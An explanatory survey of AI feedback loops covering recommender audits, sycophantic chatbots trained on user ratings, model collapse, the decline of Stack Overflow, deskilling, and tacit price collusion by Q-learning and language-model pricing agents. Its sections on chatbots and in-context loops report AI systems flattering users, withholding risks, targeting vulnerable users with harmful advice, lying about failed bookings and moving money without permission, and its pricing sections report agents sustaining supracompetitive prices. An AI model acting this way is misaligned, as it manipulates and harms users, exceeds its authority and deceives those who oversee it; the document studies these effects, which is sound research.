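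Audits use automated accounts to measure what a platform recommends. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) cites one that found TikTok pushing accounts towards right-leaning videos, even if they had started with left-leaning ones, though other audits had conflicting results. A real user's viewing history reflects both the platform's recommendations and the user's own choices. To separate the two, *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024) compared bots that copied real users' viewing with bots that followed fixed rules. After a bot with an extreme viewing history switched to moderate videos, YouTube's recommendations soon stopped reflecting that history. Bots have no opinions to change, so audits can't measure persuasion.

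The experiments on X and the imitation YouTube don't support Trivedi and colleagues' general claim that polarisation is a by-product of recommenders that succeed at maximising engagement. But the content an algorithm promotes can matter. Gauthier and colleagues cite another experiment on X in which moving hostile political posts up or down the feed changed how people felt about the other party.

### Chatbots that learn to please

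The GPT-4o update that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring the old version on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process and let good A/B results outweigh the testers' doubts. The update also changed how the model handled memory and recent data, so OpenAI's account can't establish how much the ratings contributed.

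Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta measured the effect of such a reward in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). They trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight their training gave to predicted "love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can add to a message. They then tested each version with real users, on at least a million prompts.

| Weight on love reactions | Change in love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
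|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot learned to say goodbye because people often add a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. When the reward had the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes said "bye" repeatedly to someone who was still talking. The behaviour grew with the weight while the rest of the training stayed the same, which is strong evidence that the reward caused it. Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

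Companion chatbots can go through many rounds of such training. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of Meta's AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch, users' conversations with one version helped train the next. Seven of the eight versions released after launch increased engagement, by up to 19.4% among active users. The eighth used far more emojis than before and scored unusually well on the program that predicted users' preferences, but engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. Real users' reactions can therefore correct a model trained too hard on a predicted score, but only if users dislike the result. Each test lasted seven days, and Meta reported no measure of whether the characters were good for people.

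Users may give high ratings to advice that harms them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with either an agreeable chatbot or a more critical one. People who used the agreeable chatbot became more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The study measured intentions after one conversation, so it doesn't show whether anyone's relationships suffered.

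Data from ordinary use suggest the same. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that Claude might distort users' beliefs, make their moral judgements for them or script their personal decisions. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk were more likely than average to get a thumbs-up. Some of these users may have wanted someone else to decide.

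However, people don't always prefer flattery. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a small study of people solving technical problems, participants found a less agreeable chatbot more engaging and felt they improved more with it. But they rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable, so those ratings would have done little to correct the flattering one. Even after the GPT-4o episode, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that a chatbot was still flattering and agreeable on average across 30 decision tasks.

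### Loops during a model's use

A language model can change its own later inputs without any retraining. In 2024 Alexander Pan and three co-authors used the term in-context reward hacking for cases where a model pursues a goal over several rounds, adjusting to the results of its earlier outputs, and causes harmful side effects. In one of their simulations, an agent trying to attract engagement on Twitter used its earlier posts to write more engaging ones, which also became more toxic. In another example, an agent didn't have enough money in an account to pay a bill, so it moved funds without permission.

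The feedback arrives in the text the model reads and doesn't change its parameters. Freezing a model therefore doesn't prevent the loop, and a test with only one question and answer can't detect it.

Training can also reward a model for changing the person it is talking to. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) simulated people who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation higher. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made people more likely to try it. This has the same structure as the two-week news app, with turns of a conversation in place of weeks. The researchers acknowledge that the setup is unrealistic, because every simulated user had a good experience.

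### Telling rewarded influence from a by-product

If training rewards influence, developers can remove the reward. If the influence is a by-product, they have to limit the effect on people directly.

Flattery can involve both. Meta's experiment showed that rewarding a chatbot for users' approval makes it more sycophantic. But when a flattered user becomes less willing to apologise, that change is a by-product, because it doesn't itself earn a better rating. If training also counts later conversations, the user's greater trust may improve ratings too.

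Several tests could help to separate the two explanations:

| Test | If training rewards the influence | If it is a by-product |
|---|---|---|
| Stop counting later clicks or ratings | The influence weakens | Little changes |
| Give each learner's users to another learner | The influence weakens | Little changes |
| Look for choices that lose clicks now | They occur where they pay off later | They are rare or random |
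| Compare users who reward the influence with users who don't | The system treats them differently | It treats them alike if their tastes are alike |

The third test needs care because recommenders also lose clicks when they show a user unfamiliar items to learn about them. Swapping users can fail when their tastes have drifted apart, as the news simulation showed.

In another simulation, Williams and colleagues found the pattern in the last row. Only 2% of the simulated users gave a chatbot therapist good ratings for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged the behaviour in them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity didn't detect the change. When the researchers filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the results varied. A booking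 assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk people out of travelling.

The model's written reasoning was poor evidence of its motives, since it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) instead separately measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how much it changes people's beliefs and behaviour. Those measures can show that a model manipulates people, but researchers have to change the reward to find out whether training rewarded the manipulation.

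A common proposal for making chatbots less flattering is to train them on longer-term outcomes. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post about the April update, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Han and colleagues likewise suggest training on whether users return and how much they trust the chatbot. This could discourage flattery that people later regret. But in the news app it amounts to raising γ, which also increases the reward for changing what satisfies people. A company could test for this effect by training two versions that differ only in γ, then comparing how satisfied users are and how far their tastes and beliefs have moved.

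## When AI weakens the human knowledge it depends on

Language models learned to program partly from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions for free. Many programmers now ask a chatbot instead, so they publish fewer questions and answers for later models to learn from. AI could similarly weaken any other knowledge it learns from people, including skills that experts lose without practice.

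The loop might correct itself, since people would have a reason to return to the forum if chatbots' answers got worse. But the people who answer questions there may have left by then. AI companies could also find other data, and chatbots would then stay useful while the public record shrank.

### Training on a model's own output

AI also adds text to the web, and later models may train on it. This can damage those models, an effect that Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) called "model collapse" in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. The models lose rare content first, and eventually their output bears little resemblance to the original data.

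*RAG Collapse* (2026) explains the cause with a die. Someone rolls a fair die ten times, then reweights it to match the results. If no 2 came up, which happens about 16% of the time, the new die can never roll a 2.

The same process narrows a bell curve. Suppose each generation draws n samples from the current curve and fits the next curve to them. It estimates the variance σ² by adding up the squared distances from the samples' own average and dividing by n. The samples lie closer to their own average than to the true one, so the estimate is slightly too small on average:

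E[σ²(t+1)] = (1 − 1/n) × σ²(t)

After t generations, the expected variance is (1 − 1/n)^t of the original. After 100 generations, 37% remains if n = 100, but only 0.003% if n = 10.

Statisticians usually correct this bias by dividing by n − 1, which keeps the expected variance constant. But Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance shrinks to zero even with this correction. For example, if the variance were equally likely to rise or fall by half each time, its average wouldn't change, but one rise and one fall would leave 1.5 × 0.5 = 75% of it.

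With trillions of words of training text, 1/n is tiny and common knowledge barely changes. Rare facts are much more likely to disappear. If each generation repeats facts at random, in proportion to how often they appeared before, a fact that appears once has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first generation and an 84% chance within ten. A fact that appears 100 times will almost certainly survive all ten. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, argue that model collapse therefore does the most harm to communities with little text in the training data.

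Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new version on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. But when they also trained each generation on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

### Keeping the original data

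Developers rarely throw away all their old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained successive generations of small language models on simple children's stories. The error kept rising when they replaced the earlier data with each generation's output, but stayed level or fell when they added the output to the earlier data. Models still got worse, though more slowly, when the dataset grew but contained only the latest model's output.

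A simple statistical model explains the difference. With replacement, every generation adds the same amount of squared error, so the total after t generations is t times the first generation's error. With accumulation, generation i supplies only 1/i of the data, so it adds only 1/i² as much squared error as the first generation. The total, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, never exceeds 1.65 times the first generation's error.

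Accumulation protected image models less well. Models trained on photographs of faces slowly got worse and seemed to stop generating details such as glasses.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict these results mostly because it defines collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say a model has collapsed if its error keeps growing. *Strong Model Collapse* compares training on mixed data with training on the same amount of real data, and proves that collapse generally persists unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. A model's error can stop growing and still be higher than it would have been with real data alone.

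Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers. They conclude that the most alarming predictions rely on unrealistic assumptions, such as developers deleting all earlier data. They still consider the loss of rare content a serious threat. Hardt's result about small shares of real data doesn't rule out this threat, because it assumes unlimited samples, which prevent rare facts from disappearing by chance.

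### Synthetic data in 2026

Developers now generate training text on purpose. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens (words or parts of words) made for a family of models, the largest of which trained on 17 trillion tokens in total. Most of this text rephrases selected web pages, for example by turning an article into questions and answers.

Rephrasing can get more out of a limited amount of human writing. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), it was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much as showing a model the same text repeatedly, and it didn't cause collapse. *It's All Training* (2026) describes small models trained entirely on synthetic text derived mainly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. One of them beat otherwise identical models trained on ordinary Wikipedia text or educational PDFs by 11 to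 17 percentage points. But the models did worse than competitors on tests of broad knowledge because their source articles covered too little.

Developers who select and check their data can therefore avoid the kind of collapse that Shumailov and colleagues produced. But rephrasing last year's answers can't provide an explanation of a bug in software released this year. Careful training also doesn't protect a model that searches the web while it works. *RAG Collapse* reports that a model's answers become less varied when it retrieves documents it wrote.

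### Fewer public questions and answers

The best early evidence on Stack Overflow comes from *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024), which compared the site with similar ones that ChatGPT should have affected less, including Russian and Chinese sites whose users had limited access to ChatGPT. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to those sites.

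By July 2026, the decline from the 2014 peak had grown to more than 99%, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July*. That implies a peak of roughly 200,000 questions a month. AI can't explain all of the decline, because the number of questions peaked long before chatbots became popular (Poleg, *Questions Humans Still Ask*). Techzine reports that many users also blame hostile moderators and strict rules about which questions the site accepts.

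Those complaints don't explain why activity dropped so suddenly after ChatGPT's release, but they may have made the drop larger, since chatbots don't close questions as duplicates the way moderators do. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) found no similar decline on Reddit, where people come for conversation as well as answers.

The remaining questions are harder. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to sort Python programming questions by difficulty. Basic questions fell from 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 7% three years after its release, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. Easy questions declined mainly on topics with plenty of existing data.

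The conclusion that complex knowledge persists is true only of its share of questions. The share of advanced questions rose about 3.6-fold, but the total number of questions on Stack Overflow fell by about 80% in 2025 alone. Unless Python questions fell much less than questions on the rest of the site, people now ask fewer advanced questions too.

People still ask for help, now in private chats. AI companies may be able to learn from these chats, but other programmers can't find them. The archive of about 24 million questions is still useful, although it is gradually going out of date.

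Evidence on Wikipedia and news sites is weaker. The Wikimedia Foundation reported in October 2025 that human page views on Wikipedia had fallen by about 8% in a year. It blamed AI summaries in search results and a shift towards social video, but one site's trend doesn't show how much each contributed. Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of searches with an AI summary and 15% of searches without one. Google decides which searches get a summary, so some of that gap may come from differences in what people searched for.

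Fewer visits can still reduce how much people write. Wikipedia recruits editors and donors from its readers, and many news sites depend on advertising and subscriptions.

### How better advice could erode knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a society that loses its shared knowledge even though AI gives everyone accurate personal advice. In one example, a doctor needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and specific knowledge about the patient, which is useless without the general knowledge.

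A doctor who studies a case learns something about the patient and adds a little to what the profession knows. Other doctors get nearly all the benefit of that added knowledge, so it is an externality and doesn't affect how hard the doctor studies. If AI gives good advice about each patient, doctors study less and the profession learns less, while existing knowledge goes out of date as diseases and treatments change. With less general knowledge, studying a patient is less useful, so the next generation of doctors studies even less.

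Let X be the precision of general knowledge, which is 1 divided by the variance of the error in it. Then

X(t+1) = 1 / [Σ² + 1/(X(t) + λE(t))]

Here E is total effort, λ is the general knowledge that each unit of effort adds, and Σ² measures how much the world changes each period.

Knowledge can collapse if ε, the elasticity of effort, is above 4, but not if it is below 4. This elasticity is the percentage by which people reduce their effort when the payoff from effort falls by 1%. When the stock of knowledge, X, is small, maintaining it takes effort proportional to X², but people choose effort proportional to X^(ε/2). If X halves, maintaining it takes a quarter as much effort. With ε = 2, people still make half as much effort as before, so knowledge recovers. With ε = 6, they make only an eighth as much, so knowledge keeps falling.

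Below that line, more accurate AI reduces general knowledge, but any small amount that survives can grow again. Above it, society has two stable states, one with a lot of general knowledge and one with none, and a tipping point between them. More accurate AI raises the tipping point. Beyond a critical accuracy, the high-knowledge state disappears and knowledge collapses from any starting level. Better sharing of what people learn has the opposite effect.

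The welfare of each generation rises with AI accuracy at first and then falls. A summary by the MIT Stone Center therefore recommends a temporary moratorium on agentic AI, to let knowledge recover, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. The right cap would be very difficult to set. When people share knowledge widely and ε is above 4, the best accuracy in the model is more than 80% of the level that causes collapse, and nobody knows that level.

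*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that no one has measured the elasticity ε, although the main result depends on it. An elasticity of 4 would be high, since economists usually find that working hours respond to pay with an elasticity below 1. But people may give up studying more readily than paid work.

The same paper questions the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge. That assumption no longer holds in mathematics, where AI systems find new proofs. Acemoglu and colleagues do consider AI-generated knowledge in an extension of their model, in which some knowledge survives even in the worst state. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, adds that the model's generations don't overlap, so older people can't teach younger ones. Robbins argues that adding older people to the model would change its stability results.

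Public forum answers have a real externality, because they also help people who later run into the same obscure problem. The decline of Stack Overflow shows that people publish less, but it doesn't show that they know less.

### Losing skills through lack of practice

Experts can also lose a skill when AI does part of their work. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues published a study of four Polish medical centres that had started using AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the software and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

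The estimated drop is 6 percentage points, but with this number of patients the true drop could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5. Lost skill may be the cause, but doctors may also have been more rushed, since the centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, which suggests that the patients or working conditions had changed too. The study also can't show whether a few weeks of practice without AI would restore the old rate.

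Randomised experiments give firmer evidence about people who are still learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey and gave some of them access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students with a standard chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students who never had AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided almost all of the harm.

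Lost skill could eventually affect the AI itself. Trivedi and colleagues imagine radiologists who get used to confirming an AI system's suggestions while the system trains on their confirmations. If the radiologists stop noticing a certain kind of error, those errors enter the training data as correct diagnoses. Nobody has yet measured this whole loop in a hospital.

### Language, opinions and lock-in

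People have started to use words that chatbots favour. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues analysed about 740,000 hours of academic talks and podcasts and found an abrupt rise in words such as "delve" and "meticulous" after ChatGPT's release. Some speakers may have been reading scripts that ChatGPT helped to write, but this is less likely in casual podcasts.

A change in vocabulary is mostly harmless, but AI can also shift opinions. In a 2023 experiment, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI writing assistant that favoured one side, and both their texts and their answers to a later survey leaned towards that side. The researchers had deliberately biased the assistant, and they didn't test how long the effect lasted.

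In 2025 Tianyi Alex Qiu and three co-authors proposed the lock-in hypothesis, which describes what could happen if such effects feed back into training. A model learns common beliefs from people and repeats them to its users. A user may treat the model's agreement as independent evidence, even though the model learned the belief from people like them. The user then writes about the belief with more confidence, and that writing becomes training data for the next model. A society could become stuck with a false belief that few people still question.

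This pattern appeared in simulations. In records of real conversations with GPT models, the variety of ideas also dropped suddenly after new versions came out and stayed lower. The timing fits the hypothesis, but new versions can also attract different users or tasks, which could also explain the drop. The records don't show that people's beliefs narrowed outside the chats, or that later models learned from the change.

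Using several AI systems that learn from different communities might reduce the risk. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) study AI systems that learn from people's beliefs and influence them in turn. In their model, replacing specialised local systems with a single global one makes people worse informed about at least one subject, and a system that updates too quickly can't reliably improve learning across a wide range of settings.

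### Payments, restrictions and new sources of data

As human knowledge becomes scarcer, AI companies have more reason to pay for it. OpenAI signed a partnership with Stack Overflow in 2024, and Google reportedly agreed to pay Reddit about $60 million a year. But the money goes to the platforms and not to the volunteers who answer questions, so licensing may keep a website running without bringing its contributors back.

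Website owners can also block the programs that collect training data. Shayne Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that, within about a year, restrictions came to cover more than 28% of the most important sources in a widely used dataset. Blocking lets owners charge for access, but it also makes data harder to get for researchers and small developers, who can't afford many licences.

Another option is for AI companies to pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write examples and grade answers, an incentive Stack Overflow never offered. But the results usually stay private, and the experts may use AI themselves. Kolt and colleagues warn of a feedback loop when people who label training data pass the work on to a model. In a small 2023 experiment, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33–46% of the online workers used a language model to complete a text-summarising task.

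The most promising substitute for human text is practice on tasks that a computer can check. For example, software can test a program or verify a formal proof. In early 2025, DeepSeek showed that a model could greatly improve its reasoning through rewards for correct answers, without studying human solutions, although it had first trained on ordinary human text. This works less well where people disagree about the right answer or where checking is slow, as with a medical treatment whose effects take ten years to appear.

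Programming is one of the fields where work is easiest to check, so AI may need Stack Overflow less than it needs the shared sources of other fields. A coding agent can run new software, find a bug and test a fix without reading anyone's answer. Other programmers would benefit only if someone published the fix, and Stack Overflow has banned AI-generated answers since shortly after ChatGPT's release.

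## Pricing algorithms and competition

Pricing software also learns from data that it helps to produce, because rivals' prices are partly reactions to its own. Two such programs can end up charging supracompetitive prices, higher than competing sellers would reach in a single round of competition, even if the programs never exchange a message and neither seller intended it. In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices high without an agreement because each expects the others to respond to a price cut.

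### Why a price cut may not pay

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Each earns $50 a day if both charge a high price and $20 a day if both compete. If only one cuts its price, it earns $90 that day. On a single day, cutting is the best response to a rival's high price. But the stations meet again the next day, so their software can reach high prices in five steps:

1. Each program records the other's prices.
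2. One program cuts its price and gains customers.
3. The other program matches the cut, and both stations' profits fall.
4. After several such episodes, both programs have data showing that a cut brings one good day and then several bad ones.
5. One program raises its price, the other follows, and neither gains by cutting again.

Whether cutting pays depends on the discount factor δ, which is the value today of a dollar earned tomorrow. Let C be the daily profit from cooperating, D the profit from undercutting once, and N the profit from competing. If a cut leads to competition forever, it gains D − C today and loses C − N on every later day. Those losses are worth (C − N) × δ/(1 − δ) today, so keeping the price high pays if

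δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N)

For the petrol stations, this is (90 − 50)/(90 − 20) = 0.57. Most firms are far more patient than that, because at an interest rate of 10% a year, a dollar tomorrow is worth more than 99.9 cents today. The punishment doesn't need to last forever. With δ = 0.95, two days of competition cost the undercutter about $56, more than the $40 it gained.

Sellers find it harder to notice every price cut and to arrive at the same high price without talking. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends the condition to a rival that detects a cut only with probability ρ, which makes the threshold (D − C)/(D − C + ρ(C − N)). For the petrol stations, the threshold rises from 0.57 to 0.73 if the rival notices half of all cuts, and to 0.93 if the rival notices a tenth. Software that checks prices all day lowers the threshold again by catching more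 cuts.

The condition shows only that high prices can be an equilibrium. Competing every day is an equilibrium too, so researchers have to run the algorithms to find out which equilibrium results.

### Programs that learned to punish

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and three co-authors ran the best-known test, using Q-learning. Each program kept an estimate, Q(s, p), of the long-run value of charging price p in state s. The state was the pair of prices from the previous round, so each program helped to determine the state that the other faced, as in a Markov game. After every round, a program adjusted its estimate by a fraction α towards what it had just observed:

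Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, p) + α × [profit + δ × max Q(s′, p′)]

The last term is the estimated value of the best price in the next state, s′. This term lets a program learn that a price cut can be profitable now but lead to a worse state later. The programs began by choosing prices mostly at random and gradually shifted to those with the highest estimated values.

Calvano and his co-authors measured the result with a profit-gain index:

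Δ = (average profit − competitive profit)/(monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit index equals 0 if sellers earn what they would under competition and 1 if they earn as much as a monopolist that owned them all. If two petrol stations would each earn $20 a day under competition and at most $50 a day when both charge the same price, an average profit of $44 gives an index of 0.8. Pairs of Q-learning programs typically scored between 0.7 and 0.9.

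To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. Although nobody had programmed it to punish price cuts, the other program responded by cutting its own price, which made the first cut unprofitable. Over the next several rounds, both prices rose back to roughly their old level.

Critics objected that the learning takes far too long for a real market. The researchers stopped a run only when each program's preferred price in every state had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. If prices changed once an hour, those rounds alone would take more than 11 years. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reviews later studies that also dispute whether the programs coordinate. Some found that prices can stay high because programs stop experimenting too early. Another found that prices can become competitive if programs also learn from what they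 would have earned at other prices.

However, slow learning can also delay competitive pricing. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested seven standard learning programs in a market where the cheaper seller wins every customer. Most pairs ended up near the competitive price, but pairs that learned only from their own profits usually took hundreds of thousands of rounds to get there, and some took millions.

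### Petrol stations in Germany

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public agency, which passes the prices on to apps for drivers. The rule was meant to help drivers find cheap petrol, but it also lets stations' software monitor every rival's prices. Pricing software that uses machine learning became widely available in Germany in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied how this software affected stations' margins, the difference between the retail price and the wholesale cost.

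No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers inferred it from how stations set prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), who co-wrote the paper, explain the method in a summary with the same title. The researchers tracked four measures: how often a station changed its price each day, how quickly it responded to rivals, how it responded to oil prices, and how it responded to local weather. For each measure, they identified the week of the sharpest change, or break, in a station's behaviour. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of its breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the breaks occurred in the summer of 2017.

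Adopters may have differed from other stations in ways that also affect margins, such as better managers. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since a head office may help all its stations buy software. By this method, adoption raised margins by about 15%, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none had.

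This pattern supports the idea that the software weakened competition. If it had only forecast demand better, it should have helped stations without competitors too. The pattern also doesn't fit a theory by Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay, in which one fast program can raise everyone's prices because slower rivals expect it to undercut them immediately. In German markets with two stations, one adopter was not enough to raise prices.

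The timing suggests that the programs learned. In a 2021 draft by Assad and colleagues, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a market had adopted the programs. Stations in such markets also became more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut. In the draft, which used somewhat different markers, margins rose by 38%, or 3.2 cents a litre.

The researchers may have misclassified some stations, because a new manager could also change how a station sets prices. They also couldn't tell whether competing stations bought software from the same company. A shared supplier could coordinate prices directly, without separate programs learning to do so. The researchers report no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any petrol brand or software firm.

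### Language models that set prices

A language model can start setting prices without long training in the market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of GPT-4 agents into Calvano's simulated market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw the last 100 rounds of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation or punishment. Each unit cost $1 to supply. The competitive price was $1.47, and a monopolist would have charged about $1.92.

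The researchers compared two versions of the instructions in 21 runs each. One repeated that the agent shouldn't undermine profitability, while the other reminded it that lower prices usually sell more. Both led to prices above the competitive level. Prices averaged $1.69 under the second version. They were higher under the first, sometimes above the monopoly level, and profits were nearly those of a monopoly. A shopkeeper could easily choose the first version without thinking of collusion. When the researchers repeated it in 2026 with the much newer GPT-5.2, prices averaged $1.79.

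Agents often wrote that they should avoid a price war. To test whether these notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to early rounds, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it set its price again. Over 3,024 trials, prices rose by about 4 cents. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by about the same amount. The notes therefore influence prices, but the effect was small compared with the 20 cents or more by which average prices exceeded the competitive level.

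The agents also punished each other's price cuts only mildly. Under the first version of the instructions, an agent's price was about 10 cents lower for every dollar its rival had cut in the previous round, and under the second, it was about 2 cents lower. An agent that predicts a price war may avoid cutting its price altogether, so it never observes how weak the response would be.

### Sellers with different agents

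Real sellers buy software from different companies and give it different instructions. Keppo and colleagues tested such differences in the same simulated market, using a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model. They ran each pairing of agents ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds per run. Patient agents had a discount factor of 0.95, and impatient ones counted only current profit.

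| Pair of sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two impatient agents | About 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| Only one sees the other's past prices | 7% |
| Language model and Q-learning program | 2–8%, without settling |
| Larger and smaller versions of the model | 21% |

Most differences weakened collusion without eliminating it. A difference in model size had almost no effect on the final price, because the larger model kept its price steady and the smaller one learned to follow.

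Keppo and colleagues also conclude that adding more sellers breaks up collusion. They report prices 36%, 11% and 3% above the competitive level for three, four and five sellers. But these figures all use the competitive price for two sellers, and that price falls as sellers are added. Solving the paper's demand equation for each number of sellers gives larger increases:

| Sellers | Competitive price | Price the agents reached | Increase |
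|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.47 | $1.80 | 22% |
| 3 | $1.37 | $2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.33 | $1.63 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.31 | $1.51 | 15% |

Adding sellers made collusion slower and less stable, but it didn't restore competition. Three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price. With four, prices ended up as far above the competitive level as with two, although they took almost three times as long to settle. With five, prices never settled within 1,000 rounds, but the lowest final price still averaged 15% above the competitive level.

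Lee studied markets with four sellers and varied which models the sellers used, choosing from the cheapest ones from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Lee ran 11 combinations 20 times each, with 200 rounds per run. The competitive price was again $1.33, and the monopoly price was $2.05.

| Models used by the four sellers | Profit-gain index | Average price |
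|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 0.79 | $1.91 |
| Gemini only | 0.72 | $2.29 |
| DeepSeek only | 0.24 | $1.51 |
| GPT only | −0.15 | $2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | $2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | $1.82 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | $1.56 |
| One of each | 0.02 | $1.41 |

In most runs, GPT's agents drifted to prices so far above the monopoly level that they lost too many customers. GPT's negative score therefore reflects overpricing, not competition. A regulator who looked only at profits would miss the harm from these high prices.

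Keppo and colleagues recommend a variety of algorithms to protect consumers. In Lee's experiment, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive overall than single-model markets, although the market with one of each model was clearly less collusive than the average single-model market. Which models competed mattered more than whether the market was mixed. Gemini always opened at $3.00 and mostly stopped changing its price after about 30 rounds, so markets with Gemini tended to settle at higher prices. The evidence for any particular pair is weak, because none of the effects of mixing two models remained significant after Lee corrected for the number of comparisons.

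Lee's results also challenge the idea that punishment keeps prices high. After round 30, Gemini agents responded to a new undercut with a price cut only 22% of the time, and Claude agents only 18%. Yet these models reached the highest profits when competing against copies of themselves. Their prices seem to have stayed high largely because the agents stopped adjusting them.

If so, the high prices weren't an equilibrium, because a seller could have gained by cutting its price. In Lee's market, a seller that drops to $1.50 while three rivals charge the monopoly price raises its profit by about 70%. DeepSeek agents undercut Gemini agents on a small scale, pricing about 6 cents lower on average, and earned more, even though Gemini's high prices had made those profits possible. A more aggressive agent might have brought prices down much further.

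### What the agent can see

How a seller sets up an agent can matter as much as which model the seller chooses. Bichler and colleagues compared two setups in their market where the cheaper seller wins every customer. In the first, agents saw the full history of prices, including their rival's, and set a new price every round. In the second, agents saw only a summary of their own results and, every 25 or 50 rounds, chose the probability of charging each possible price.

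With two agents of the first kind, prices stayed high and customers kept only 15% of the total gains from trade, compared with 95% with two agents of the second kind. In further tests in a market like Calvano's, most of the difference came from the information the agents had. Hiding the rival's price, or replacing the full history with a summary, roughly halved the price increase. Letting agents choose probabilities instead of a single price made little difference.

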